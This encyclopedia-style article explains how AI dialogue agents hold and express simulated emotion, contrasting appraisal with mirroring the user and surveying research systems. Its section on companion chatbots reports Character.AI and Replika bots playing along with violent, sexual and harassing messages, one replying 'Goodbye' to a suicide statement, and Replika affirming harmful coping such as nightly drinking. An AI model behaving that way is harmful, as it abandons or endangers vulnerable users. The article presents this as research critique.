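# Emotional state in AI dialogue agents: consistent feeling without mirroring the user

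## What it means for a dialogue agent to have an emotional state

A dialogue agent is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, a system trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. People ask them for train times, practise languages with them and talk to them for company. The replies have an emotional tone whether or not a developer planned one. For example, the same correction to a timetable can sound brisk, apologetic or cheerful.

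An agent has an emotional state when its software keeps a record of the agent's own simulated emotion and uses that record to shape its replies. The record can be as small as two numbers or a sentence. Using the term doesn't imply that the agent experiences anything. Psychologists still disagree about whether emotion words imply experience. According to the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, some researchers use "emotion" and "mood" only for creatures that can report what they feel, while others extend both words to infants and animals. An engineer doesn't need to resolve this disagreement, because a stored value of −0.4 changes a reply in the same way on either view.

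In one example, a traveller sends five messages to an agent. The first is a friendly greeting. The second is angry, because the agent gave the wrong time for a train. In the third, the traveller apologises and explains that their father is in hospital. The fourth is a practical question. In the fifth, the traveller reports that their father is well.

### How a chat model produces a reply

For each reply, the application sends the model a single text containing a system prompt, which the developer writes and the user normally does not see, followed by the messages so far. The model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, the software picks one and appends it, and this repeats until the reply is complete. When the next message arrives, the application sends the whole text again with the new messages at the end.

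A user's anger two minutes ago doesn't change the model itself. It affects the new reply only because the angry words are still in the model's input. Products with a memory feature typically store notes and paste them back into that input. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes this arrangement as a stateless process with isolated outputs, and contrasts it with human feelings, which change gradually and depend on what came before.

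A transcript preserves some emotional history, but it records only what the two parties wrote, so the model has to work out afresh each time what mood the agent should be in. Croissant, Schofield and colleagues (2023), in *An Appraisal-Based Chain-of-Emotion Architecture for Affective Language Model Game Agents*, point out that a bare log of observations is a poor basis for interpretation. They suggest that an agent with emotions should also keep a record of its own emotional progression.

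Developers usually maintain a dialogue agent's emotional state by writing it into the prompt. *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*, a 2026 paper about simulated patients, uses a system prompt with a fixed part, which gives the patient's name and age, and a part that the software rewrites at every turn to describe how dominant and how warm the patient currently is, at five levels each. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026), a crowd simulation, gives each agent five fixed personality numbers, two changing emotion numbers and a list of its six most recent notable events, stored as text so that they can go straight into the next prompt. Engineers can also change a model's internal activations, which include representations of emotion concepts. Otherwise, the program has to put any stored information about an agent's mood into words before it can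 affect a reply.

### Four separate jobs

People who call an agent emotional may mean that it does any of four things. Recognising means estimating what the user feels. Holding an emotional state means keeping the agent's own simulated emotion from one message to the next. Expressing means choosing words that show an emotion, and regulating means changing the state or limiting its effect, for instance by letting it settle after an upset. A system can do one of these without the others. Software that flags angry customers for a supervisor recognises emotion without holding an emotional state, and an agent instructed in its system prompt to be cheerful can express emotion without having a state that changes.

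*Dynamic Emotional Language Adaptation in Multiparty Interactions with Agents* (Irfan, Narayanan and Kennedy, 2020) describes a storytelling character with separate processes for recognising the user's reaction and for holding, expressing and regulating its own emotional state. To recognise the user's reaction, the system analyses half a second of video after the character speaks, the energy of the user's voice and the wording of the user's answer. A rule-based engine holds the character's emotion and mood. To express them, a dialogue manager supplies several candidate lines with different emotional content, and a planner picks one. The engine also regulates the mood by moving it steadily back towards a base level that the character's personality determines.

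Any such agent faces a conflict between pleasing the user and staying close to its own mood. The planner rewards a line for pleasing the user and penalises it for being far from the character's mood. The balance depends on the character's agreeableness *A*, a number from −1 to 1. The user's pleasure has weight (*A* + 1)/2 and the character's mood has weight (1 − *A*)/2. At *A* = 0.6, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. At *A* = 1, the character's mood has no weight in the choice of line, so an agent can have an emotional state and still act only to please the user. The accompanying user study was a proof of concept that gives good evidence that distinct personalities are feasible, but little evidence beyond that.

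Events that don't involve the user can also help regulate an agent's emotional state. *Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (2026) presents a companion called Auri with a simulated daily life. In one example, a pleasant meal brings Auri's low state back towards its baseline, and Auri then responds to a user's mishap with playful support. A nightly rest phase also restores the balance. This makes the agent's state partly independent of the user's latest message, though a user who has just had a mishap may not want a reply whose playfulness depends on an unrelated event in the agent's day.

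### Names for emotions, and numbers

A program can store an emotion as a category, such as anger or relief, or as a position on a few scales. The common scales are valence (pleasant or unpleasant), arousal (excited or calm) and dominance (in control or not). *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) traces them to 1950s studies in which people rated words between pairs of opposites, and three dimensions accounted for most of the variation. In *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026), contentment has the coordinates 0.75, 0.22 and 0.564, and sadness has −0.896, −0.424 and −0.672.

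Representing emotions as numbers makes gradual change easy, since a program can move a valence from −0.6 to −0.5 but cannot move the label "sadness" a sixth of the way to "calm". However, numbers also lose information. *ALMA*, Gebhard's 2005 design for virtual characters, includes an influential table of such values. Anger has a valence of −0.51 and an arousal of 0.59, and fear has −0.64 and 0.60, so the two differ almost entirely in dominance (0.25 against −0.43). Distress and pity have identical values on all three scales. Gebhard filled some gaps in the table by analogy with similar emotions, and another table might separate the two. Still, the scales cannot represent that distress concerns one's own trouble and pity somebody else's, which is the most important distinction for an agent that answers unhappy people.

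### Fast, slow and stable

Psychologists separate emotion from mood, and both from personality, largely by cause and duration. *What are emotions?* (Scherer, 2005) defines an emotion as a short, intense episode in response to a particular event. A mood is weaker and more diffuse, may have no apparent cause, and can last for hours or days. Dispositions such as irritability belong to personality and make certain moods and emotions more likely. Scherer also distinguishes interpersonal stances, the manner someone adopts towards another person in an exchange, such as polite, distant, warm or supportive. Much of what people call a chatbot's warmth is a stance in this sense, and it can stay the same while the underlying emotion changes.

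Gebhard turned the three time scales into settings. An emotion in ALMA fades in, for example, a minute. A mood needs about ten minutes to move from one region of the three scales to another, and up to twenty to drift back to its default. The default comes from personality by a weighted sum. For dominance the sum is

0.25 × openness + 0.17 × conscientiousness + 0.60 × extraversion − 0.32 × agreeableness,

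and a character with the values 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 has a default dominance of 0.50. Active emotions pull the mood towards their average position, and more of the same push it further out, so that several frights in a row can turn slight anxiety into severe anxiety.

In this design, only emotions change a mood, apart from the drift back, a simplification Gebhard adopted knowingly. *Towards Modeling the Interplay of Personality, Motivation, Emotion, and Mood* (Shvo, Buhmann and Kapadia, 2019) adds the reverse influence, so that the current mood also alters how intense a new emotion becomes. In a chatbot, the layer that changes most slowly is the persona, the stable character that the agent presents. Its usual tone is the persona baseline, to which the agent returns when nothing is affecting its mood. On this scheme, the agent's regret about the train time should fade within a message or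 two. Its subdued mood after the hospital news should outlast the practical question, and the traveller should meet the same character next week.

### What an event means to whom

In appraisal theory, an emotion comes from a person's judgement of what an event means for their own goals and values, not directly from the event. Croissant and colleagues list some of the things people judge, including whether the event matters to a goal, how certain it is, who caused it and whether the person can cope with it.

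When a dialogue agent gives a traveller the wrong train time, the error threatens a goal that matters to the traveller, it is certain, and someone else caused it. These conditions tend to produce anger. For an agent whose persona values being useful and accurate, the error is also bad and certain, but the agent caused it and can still do something to put it right, so the resulting emotion is regret. The agent's software could not have calculated that regret from the traveller's anger alone.

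Mirroring is a shortcut in which the agent expresses the same emotion as the user, at an intensity that rises and falls with the user's. When the traveller is sad about the hospital, a mirroring agent writes sadly too, and more so as the traveller sounds sadder. An agent that appraises the news may instead respond with concern, or with calm and practical attention, which differ from the traveller's sadness and fit the situation better.

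An agent that mirrors the user's emotions and one that appraises events itself can look alike from outside. If a traveller says their father is in hospital, both agents become more negative, and an observer who logged only valence would have trouble telling them apart. They differ when the event stays the same but the wording changes. If the traveller mentions the hospital in one flat sentence, the mirroring agent goes flat too, while the appraising agent is still concerned because the father is still in hospital. An agent can also match the user's emotion without mirroring it. If the father recovers and the traveller and agent are both glad, the agent's gladness can rest on its own appraisal of the good news. The distinction matters in practice because companion chatbots now in use do measurably follow their users' emotions.

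### Estimating emotion from text

Both kinds of agent need some estimate of the user's emotion, and software has three common ways to get one from text. The oldest method, and the one that needs the least computing, is a word list. For *VADER*, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) had ten people rate each of about 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons from −4 to +4, and kept about 7,500 of them. "Okay" scores 0.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. Five rules then adjust the scores for things such as negation and emphasis. According to VADER's *About the Scoring*, the program adds up the adjusted scores and scales the sum *x* to between −1 and +1. The code does this by dividing *x* by √(*x*² + 15). "Good" has a score of 1.9, so "The book was good" comes out at 0.44, the value in VADER's *Python Code Example*. "Kind of good" gets 0.38.

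On tweets, VADER's scores correlated with the average judgement of 20 people at 0.881, about as closely as a single human rater's did (0.888). VADER does worse when a message conveys emotion without emotional words. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) contains 192 short stories of this type. In one, a man finds his brother's signature on the withdrawals that emptied his daughter's college fund. VADER's typical score had the wrong sign for six of the eight emotions. For example, it typically scored stories of rage as slightly positive and stories of amazement as clearly negative.

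The second way is to train a classifier on examples that people have labelled. *AI in Mental Health* (2025) describes one widely used collection of 58,000 Reddit comments in 27 emotion categories. Keeman tried such a classifier on the same stories. It gave them a higher probability of being emotional than matched neutral versions (0.44 against 0.24), but identified the right emotion in only 5.2% of cases, compared with 82.5% on texts with explicit emotion words. The 5.2% somewhat understates the classifier's accuracy, because none of its seven labels plainly corresponds to admiration or vigilance, two of Keeman's eight emotions, but the drop is too large for this mismatch to explain all of it.

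The third way is to ask a language model. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) instructed nine models to label posts as negative, neutral or positive. They compared the output of these models, word lists and trained classifiers with the mood tags that writers had put on about 1.7 million of their own posts. Every type of tool made more errors on posts by men. The language models were fairly small, at 8 to 30 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models might perform differently. But part of the difficulty lies in the text. In another dataset the team examined, human readers guessed the emotion in short descriptions of events after the emotion word had been removed, and they were wrong 27.8% of the time for male writers and 23.6% for female writers.

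People also hide what they feel. *LifeSide* (2026), a benchmark for companion agents, gives each simulated user a hidden thought and a separate visible utterance, and its instructions allow users to mask their feelings, disclose them partially or retreat into practical matters. The traveller's fourth message could well be such a retreat, and even a perfect reading of its words would still yield "neutral".

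### Two simple rules and why both fail

Suppose that recognition works, and that the traveller's five messages have the made-up valences below, on a scale from −1 to +1. One agent copies each value, while another stays at a mildly friendly +0.2 throughout.

| Message | Traveller's valence, which the copying agent adopts | Fixed agent's valence | An emotion that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly greeting | +0.2 | +0.2 | Friendliness |
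| Anger over the wrong train time | −0.8 | +0.2 | Regret, calmly put |
| Apology and news of the hospital | −0.6 | +0.2 | Concern |
| Practical question | 0.0 | +0.2 | Helpfulness, with some concern remaining |
| News that the father is well | +0.8 | +0.2 | Relief and gladness |

Copying the user's valence works well at the start and end of the conversation, where nobody is at fault and the news is good. This probably explains much of its appeal, but it fails in the middle. At −0.8 the agent is either as hostile as the traveller, over a mistake that was the agent's own, or so crushed that the traveller has to console it. At −0.6 it is as upset about the father as his own child is, and has no steadiness to offer. When the traveller then asks a practical question, the agent jumps to 0.0, although the father is still in hospital. Copying also removes the persona's effect on valence, since a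 stern persona and a playful one would produce the same five numbers from these messages.

The fixed agent doesn't have this instability, but it responds with the same mild cheer when the traveller's father is in hospital and when he recovers. This is inappropriate for the bad news and too muted for the good news. Moving its fixed state to 0.0 would remove the misplaced cheer, but the agent would still respond to the best and worst news in the same way, giving the traveller little reason to feel understood.

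Simple scores do not resolve the question either, because they rank the agents differently. The copying agent matches the traveller's valence exactly, while the fixed agent is off by 0.52 on average. But the fixed agent is steadier, since its valence never changes and the copying agent's moves by 0.65 from one message to the next. An agent that copies half of each value does not do much better. It responds to the traveller's anger with a valence of −0.4, which could mean either resentment or regret, and its valence is still exactly zero one message after the news about the hospital.

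## Companion chatbots that follow the user's emotion

Companion chatbots are products that people use for friendship, romance or role-play. A Replika user typically talks to one character over weeks or months, while Character.AI offers many characters, often from games and films. Users often post screenshots of these conversations on Reddit, and researchers used them to measure how closely the chatbots' emotions follow the users'. The first version of their study, from 2025, covers more than 30,000 conversations, and a revised version covers more than 17,000. In both versions, the researchers conclude that companions track and mimic what their users feel. The data support this, but the effect is weaker than the researchers' wording suggests.

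### From screenshots to emotion scores

The researchers collected images from nine forums, mostly the main ones for Character.AI (22,357 images) and Replika (11,982). They used Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can read images, to turn them into text. They prompted it to work from top to bottom and to label light grey bubbles near the right edge as the user's and darker ones near the left edge as the chatbot's. Human annotators found that the text was right in 98.9% of cases and the speaker in 88.9%. The speaker errors matter more because, if the second half of a user's message is labelled as the chatbot's, the chatbot seems to have replied in exactly the user's mood.

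A trained classifier then scored every turn for eight emotions: anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise, joy, love and optimism. Such classifiers can miss a feeling that the user only implies, as Keeman's stories showed. Finally, the researchers paired each user turn with the chatbot's next reply.

### Full and partial mirroring

The simplest test used only the strongest emotion in each turn. The researchers counted how often each user emotion was followed by each chatbot emotion, and compared the counts with those expected if the two were unrelated. The chi-squared statistic, which adds up the discrepancies, was about 15,901. With eight emotions on each side, unrelated emotions would give about 49, so chance can't explain the match.

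However, chi-squared also grows with the number of pairs. The excerpts are about five turns long, or two or three pairs each, so 30,000 conversations contain roughly 60,000 to 90,000 pairs. On that rough count, Cramér's V, which measures the strength of the association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), is only between 0.16 and 0.19.

Another test compared the mix of eight emotions in a user turn with the mix in the reply. The average cosine similarity was 0.46, where 1 means the same mix. The researchers showed that this is significantly above zero, but that test is too easy to pass. Emotion scores are never negative, so the similarity can't fall below zero, and even a reply taken from another user's conversation would usually score above zero.

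The slopes in the table estimate how much the reply's score for an emotion changes when the user's score for the same emotion changes. They come from a regression that allows each conversation its own baseline level. The last column, from the revised version of the study, shows how far the chatbot's score rose above its average for the conversation after a sudden spike in the user's emotion.

| Emotion | Slope of reply on user's turn | Rise in reply after a user's spike |
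|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.333 | 0.084 |
| Love | 0.308 | 0.073 |
| Optimism | 0.191 | 0.045 |
| Sadness | 0.166 | 0.052 |
| Disgust | 0.118 | 0.037 |
| Anger | 0.113 | 0.019 |
| Fear | 0.089 | 0.021 (not significant) |
| Surprise | 0.068 | 0.023 |

The researchers' text gives the range of slopes as 0.089 to 0.333, which leaves out the lower value for surprise in their own table.

A slope of 1 would be full mirroring, in which the reply's emotion changes as much as the user's. At 0, the reply ignores the user's emotion, and anything in between is partial mirroring. If a user's joy rises from 0.1 to 0.7, a slope of 0.333 predicts that the reply's joy will rise by 0.2. Anger has a lower slope, so the same rise in the user's anger predicts a rise of 0.07. A companion like this would sound noticeably happier after the traveller's good news about their father, but barely angrier after the complaint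 about the train.

These slopes are averages, so a slope of 0.333 could mean that every reply moves a third as far as the user did, or that one reply in three copies the user completely and the others don't react at all. The first companion would seem mildly responsive and the second erratic. Noise in the classifier pulls the slopes towards zero, so the true values may be somewhat higher. But full mirroring would produce a slope of 0.333 only if two thirds of the variation in users' joy scores were noise, which would be a lot even for a mediocre classifier.

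### Do companions amplify emotions?

The researchers write that companions "amplify positive emotions". Part of their evidence is the spike test, which takes the first user turn in each conversation where any emotion scores above 0.5 and checks whether the reply shows more of that emotion than the chatbot usually does. It does, but the increases are small. After a user turn with a joy score above 0.5, the chatbot's joy score was 0.084 above its own average. The test statistics are large (*t* = 24.3 for anger and 40.5 for joy) mostly because there are so many conversations.

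Amplifying normally means that the reply shows a bigger emotional change than the user did, or that the user's emotion keeps growing over the following turns. Slopes well below 1 count against the first meaning. Neither the regression nor the spike test addresses the second, because both measure how the chatbot responds to the user's turn, not how the user feels after the reply.

The claim about positive emotions is partly supported, though. Companions follow joy about three times as strongly as anger, and they are slightly more positive than their users. In the revised version, their average score was 0.015 higher for joy, 0.020 higher for optimism and 0.076 lower for anger. Companions seem to have a persona baseline slightly more positive than the typical user, and to partly mirror users' emotions, especially pleasant ones.

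### Other reasons why the emotions match

The slopes would be above zero even if the chatbots never responded to the user's emotion, because the chatbot and the user are discussing the same topic. When a user describes a funeral, a sensible reply will contain sad words whatever the user's tone.

Role-play makes it harder to tell mirroring from a fitting emotional response. In one exchange that the researchers list as harmful, the user announces that they have murdered the character's entire family, and the chatbot answers, "You monster! Im very mad at you!" A classifier would detect anger after a violent message, but the anger fits the story, and a character who appraised the event would be angry too. In another, a user swears at the chatbot and it screams back in rage, which is much closer to mirroring.

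Using dynamic time warping, which compares two sequences while allowing one to run slightly ahead of the other, the researchers found that a user's emotions over a conversation were closer to those of their own chatbot than to those of a randomly chosen one. This rules out the possibility that all chatbots follow the same emotional course. The similarity could still come from the shared topic, because the randomly chosen chatbot was talking about something else.

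People also mirror one another, so some matching would be normal in any friendly conversation, and users may mirror the chatbot too. To find out who sets the tone, the researchers checked whether the user or the chatbot first scored above 0.5 for each emotion. Users did so first for seven of the eight emotions, but with such short excerpts, this result may depend a good deal on who wrote first.

Users chose which conversations to post, and the researchers acknowledge that their collection over-represents extreme exchanges. The comments suggest why, since humour was the most common theme under posts with harmful chatbot output, at about a quarter of the total. The slopes are too high if users mainly post moments when a chatbot matched their mood strikingly well, and too low if they mainly post absurd mismatches. The conversations also date from January 2022 to November 2023, before the models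 behind today's companions.

A better study would use complete conversation histories from a representative group of users, as the researchers recommend. It would also have people answer the same messages, to show how much mirroring is normal. To separate mirroring from appraisal, it would keep the event the same and change how emotionally the user describes it. Experimenters can also control the chatbot's style directly, as in the later comparison of mimicry with a steady style in the Kagami chatbot.

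### Hostility and self-harm

Partial mirroring may be harmless when a user is happy, but it is riskier when the user is abusive or in danger. The researchers ran the conversations through OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text for several kinds of harm. About 27% of conversations scored high on at least one kind, including 13.5% for harassment, 10.5% for violence, 7.9% for sexual content and 0.75% for self-harm. The slopes were again positive but modest, at 0.209 for sexual content, 0.171 for violence, 0.116 for harassment and 0.046 for self-harm.

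The researchers say that users overwhelmingly start the harmful exchanges, but their counts are less clear. In the first turn, 827 users and 679 chatbots reached a high harassment score, and 662 users and 623 chatbots reached a high violence score. In the second turn, there were 780 new cases of harassment by chatbots and 529 by users. This fits chatbots that respond to abuse by joining in, but some were apparently aggressive from the start, perhaps because they were playing villains.

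GPT-4.1 then sorted the chatbots' replies to highly harmful messages into five types. It labeled the chatbots as playing along with about 60–70% of the sexual and violent messages and about 45% of the harassment, and as refusing or deflecting less than 10% of the time. For self-harm, about 12% of replies were polite refusals and 27% were incoherent or gave no answer. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4.1's labels matched those of human annotators on only 61.3% of a sample of 100 replies.

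In one of the posted conversations, a user wrote that they would try to end their life that night, and the chatbot replied "Goodbye". The reply shows almost no emotion, so it isn't mirroring. The chatbot failed to respond to what the message meant, and copying the user's despair wouldn't have been any better.

### A newer Replika: steady tone, too much agreement

Replika's tone was steadier in more recent tests. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, had a language model play nine people at high risk, including people with depression, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders. The simulated users first exchanged small talk with Replika, so that it wouldn't treat them as strangers, and then raised dangerous subjects in 25 scenarios, producing 1,674 pairs of messages.

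The simulated users' emotions varied widely. The most common label was neutral (19.4%), followed by approval, desire and confusion. Replika's replies were mostly curious (39.8%) or caring (20.7%), while anger, annoyance, disgust, nervousness and remorse each made up less than 1%. These are totals over all the conversations, so they can't be used to calculate a slope to compare with the earlier ones. Still, Replika expressed a narrower range of emotions than the users did, so it could not have been fully mirroring them.

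Yet GPT-5, which labelled the replies, classed 90.9% of them as "supportive reinforcement and mirroring". Mirroring here means affirming or echoing what the user says, which an agent can do in any tone. When one simulated user described drinking every night to cope with flashbacks, Replika gave a caring but dangerous reply: "I'll support you and help you keep this going." When users stated an intention to do something risky, 71.8% of the supportive replies were harmful. Only 1.4% of all replies rejected what the user said or set a boundary.

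Overall, 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful, but the rate varied widely by subject. It was 62.5% when users with eating disorders talked about compensating for food they had eaten, 31.2% for violent fantasies, 6.2% for self-harm as a way of coping and zero for active suicidal thoughts. Perhaps the developers have trained Replika to handle the most recognisable emergencies but not less obvious ones. Juneja and Lomidze found a higher rate of harm, 35.7%, on Character.AI, where the most common emotional labels were neutral (46.9%) and caring (15.1%).

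Simulated users in scenarios designed to provoke failures can't show how often this happens to real people. But the results do distinguish copying users' emotions from going along with whatever they want to do, which the word "mirroring" tends to conflate. A developer can prevent the first and still have a companion that does the second. Agreement with false beliefs, discussed later in connection with warmth, is a similar problem.

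### When a companion's personality changes

Even a companion that partly follows its user's mood can have a character that the user recognises and misses. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), a Harvard Gazette article, describes research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues on two updates that changed how a chatbot behaved. In February 2023, Replika's developer abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and the new model was reportedly colder and less flattering than its predecessor.

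The team classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, covering the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Many users wrote as though they had lost someone, saying their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the posts expressing such loss on the Replika forum, and 15% on the ChatGPT forum, also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a paper on how companies could end such relationships more safely, also reports that users describe grief comparable to losing a person.

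The posts can't show how many users were clinically unwell, and people who write on these forums are probably more attached than most users. De Freitas expects average users to react less strongly.

Both updates took away something people liked, which makes it harder to draw lessons from them for the design of an agent's emotional state. Replika's users lost a feature and ChatGPT's users lost warmth, so some of the anger would probably have followed even if the character had otherwise stayed the same. A sudden change to a warmer persona would better test whether people mind the change itself. Still, people complaining about a missing feature don't usually describe the product as a different person, so at least some users seem to have cared about who they were talking to as well as how pleasant it was.

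## Early systems that were told which emotion to express

Before large language models, neural chatbots often gave bland replies such as "I don't know", and researchers looked for ways to add emotion. A developer today wouldn't need the systems they built between 2017 and 2020, but those systems separated the problem of expressing a given emotion from the problem of deciding which emotion to express. A modern chatbot handles both in one step. Researchers made much more progress on the first problem than on the second.

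### The Emotional Chatting Machine

*Emotional Chatting Machine* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2017) described a program that takes a user's message and the name of an emotion as inputs. A person or another program has to choose the emotion from anger, disgust, happiness, liking, sadness and "other". In one example, a user complains of arriving late because of traffic. The program replies "I am always here to support you" when set to "like" and "The traffic is too bad!" when set to "angry".

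To train the program, the team needed millions of replies with emotion labels, which didn't exist. They trained a classifier on hand-labelled sentences from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and used it to label about 4.4 million replies. The classifier labelled only 62.3% of test sentences correctly, so many of these labels must have been wrong.

The underlying program has an encoder, which turns the user's message into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which writes the reply one word at a time, updating its own list of numbers as it goes. The Emotional Chatting Machine adds three components to the decoder.

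During training, the program learns an emotion embedding, a list of 100 numbers, for each emotion. The decoder receives the list for the chosen emotion at every step. Because the list never changes, it pushes every word toward that emotion, which can damage the grammar.

The internal memory adds an emotional state that fades. It starts with 256 numbers for the chosen emotion, *M*. At each step the decoder reads some of this memory, and the program then shrinks it:

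*M*ₜ₊₁ = *g*ₜ ⊗ *M*ₜ

Here *g*ₜ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which the program computes from the decoder's current state, and ⊗ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If an entry of *g* stays at 0.7, the matching entry of *M* falls to 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of its starting value after ten words. By the end of the reply, the program should have fully expressed the emotion, with the entries of *M* close to 0.

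The external memory separates emotion words, such as "lovely" and "awesome", from ordinary ones, such as "person" and "day". At each step, the program computes a number αₜ between 0 and 1 and uses it to divide the probability between the two lists:

- for an emotion word *w*, *P*(*w*) = αₜ × *P*ₑ(*w*)
- for an ordinary word *w*, *P*(*w*) = (1 − αₜ) × *P*ₒ(*w*)

*P*ₑ and *P*ₒ are the probabilities within each list. If αₜ is 0.3 and "lovely" has a probability of 0.2 among the emotion words, its overall probability is 0.06.

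Training minimises a loss with three terms:

*L* = −Σ *p*ₜ log *o*ₜ − Σ *q*ₜ log αₜ + ‖*M*ₘ‖

The first term is the usual prediction loss, which is large when the program assigns low probabilities *o*ₜ to the words *p*ₜ that the human writer used. In the second term, *q*ₜ is 1 where the human used an emotion word and 0 elsewhere, so a low αₜ at an emotion word adds to the loss. Ordinary words don't need a similar term, because a high αₜ already makes them less probable and so raises the prediction loss. The last term is the size of the internal memory after the final word, *m*, and minimising it pushes the memory towards zero.

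### A gap between the classifier and human readers

The team compared the machine with a plain encoder-decoder and with a version that had only the emotion embedding. The classifier checked whether each reply showed the requested emotion. Three human annotators also rated replies to 200 posts.

| System | Emotion accuracy (classifier) | Emotion (human, 0 to 1) | Content (human, 0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
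| Plain encoder-decoder | 0.179 | 0.152 | 1.255 |
| Emotion embedding only | 0.724 | 0.363 | 1.256 |
| Emotional Chatting Machine | 0.773 | 0.424 | 1.299 |

The Emotional Chatting Machine came first on all three measures. The classifier found the requested emotion in 77% of its replies, but the annotators found it in only 42%. The annotators' average seems to leave out the "other" category, which may account for some of the gap. Another likely reason is that the system learned from the classifier's labels, so it could score well by reproducing the classifier's mistakes.

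The annotators recognised the intended emotion in 70% of the replies meant to show happiness, but in only 22% of those meant to show anger and 19% of those meant to show disgust. The angry and disgusted replies also had worse content than the plain program's replies. Zhou and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of training data. That could be true of anger, but the training set had more than twice as many disgusted replies as happy ones.

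Removing the external memory reduced the classifier's accuracy score to 0.731, while removing the internal memory reduced it only to 0.749. So choosing explicit emotion words seems to have mattered more than the fading state.

Requesting an emotion also encouraged stock replies. Shen and Feng (2020), in *CDL*, give examples in which the setting "disgust" produces "You are so bad" in response both to a remark about pets living better than humans and to one about studying hard. One of the rewards in their training method favors replies from which a second model can reconstruct the user's message. "You are so bad" would score poorly because it could follow almost any message. On their dataset, the method reached an emotion accuracy of 0.823, compared with 0.753 for the Emotional Chatting Machine.

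### A state that lasts for one reply

The internal memory is an emotional state only in a very limited sense. It influences the reply, but it starts from the same learned values for each reply and is nearly empty by the last word. If the machine expressed sadness about the traveller's father, none of that sadness would remain when the traveller asked a practical question. Someone would have to choose an emotion again, from a list that includes neither regret nor concern.

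Zhou and colleagues deliberately did not have their system choose which emotion to express. They point out that a sad story might draw sympathy from a friend, anger from an irritable stranger and happiness from an enemy, so the user's message alone can't determine the right emotion. For future work, they suggest giving the chatbot a personality and some background knowledge, or having it express the emotion people most often show in response to the user's.

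### Minimising the emotional distance from the user

In *Affective Neural Response Generation* (2017), Asghar, Poupart and colleagues called it "unrealistic in applications" to require a desired emotion as input. One of their alternatives was to train a chatbot to stay emotionally close to the user. They argued that friendly messages usually get friendly replies and provocation usually leads to anger or contempt.

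They took ratings of 13,915 English words for valence, arousal and dominance, each from 1 to 9, and added a penalty to the usual prediction loss. For each word of the reply, the loss is

(1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × *p̂* × distance.

The distance is between the average word ratings of the user's message and of the reply so far. The factor *p̂* is the program's probability for the current word, and λ, which the team set to 0.5, balances the two parts. "Bored" has the ratings 2.95, 3.65 and 4.96, and "ecstatic" has 6.45, 6.95 and 5.63. If a user writes only "bored", the reply "ecstatic" has a distance of about 4.9 and the reply "bored" has a distance of zero. The emotional part of this objective therefore favours mirroring, and would favour an angry reply to the traveller's complaint about the train.

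The team also trained one version to maximise the distance and another to favour emotional words of any kind. Five people rated how emotionally appropriate 100 replies from each version were, on a scale from 0 to 2. The ordinary chatbot scored 0.41, the version that minimised the distance 0.56, the version that maximised it 0.58, and the version that favoured emotional words 0.71.

Rewarding replies for differing from the user's emotion helped just as much as rewarding them for staying close to it, so the benefit probably came from making the replies less bland rather than from emotional closeness. Asghar and colleagues conclude that the relationship between a message and its reply is usually "much more subtle" than either objective allows.

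Averaging word ratings also captures a person's feelings only crudely. When a user wished to be a billionaire, the distance-minimising chatbot replied, "But you work for the casino?" The team attributes this reply to an attempt to match the emotional tone of "billionaire" with "casino", which took no account of the user's wish.

### MIME: mimicry that depends on polarity

In *MIME*, Majumder, Hong and colleagues (2020) made mimicry depend on whether the user's emotion was positive or negative. They assumed that people usually respond to good news with positive emotion, and to bad news with a mix of shared negative emotion and some comfort or hope.

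MIME uses 32 emotions, grouped by intuition into 13 positive and 19 negative ones. It first estimates which of the 32 the user feels. It then makes one blend of the positive emotions and one of the negative emotions, in proportions that depend partly on the conversation and partly on chance. The blend with the same polarity as the user's emotion becomes the "mimicking" input, and the other the "non-mimicking" input. A learned gate sets how much of each reaches the decoder, which writes the reply.

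MIME only partly mirrors the user, because it copies neither the specific emotion nor its intensity. An angry traveller could get a reply based on guilt, which is on the negative list and would suit an agent that had given the wrong train time. But MIME doesn't represent who made the mistake, so it could produce a guilty reply only by following patterns in its training conversations.

Three annotators rated replies to 128 test conversations for empathy, from 1 to 5. MIME scored 3.87, compared with 3.71 for the best earlier system and 3.67 for a version of MIME without the mimicry step. Majumder and colleagues attribute the gap between the two versions of MIME to mimicry, but their evidence is indirect. Nothing forces the gate to favour the mimicking input, and the mimicry step also gives the network a signal of whether the user's emotion is positive. That signal might have helped even if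 the network had not learned to mimic.

Two of MIME's failures show the limits of sorting emotions into positive and negative. The team had classed surprise as positive, so MIME responded positively to most surprised users, including those who had received a nasty shock. When a user admitted envying a friend who earned a surgeon's salary, MIME wrote, "i would be so jealous!" The human listener in the dataset had replied more helpfully, and without expressing jealousy, by pointing out that surgery is a very stressful job.

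### What people said they wanted

Few of these engineers had asked users which emotions they wanted from a chatbot. Svikhnushina and Pu (2020), in *Social and Emotional Etiquette of Chatbots*, interviewed 18 people for about 40 minutes each in October 2019. Sixteen were interested in chatbots with better emotional abilities.

| User's emotion | Response that participants expected |
|---|---|
| Happiness | Happiness |
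| Loneliness or sadness | Compassion and interest |
| Anger | Disengagement |
| Disappointment | Motivation |
| Frustration | Support without judgement |

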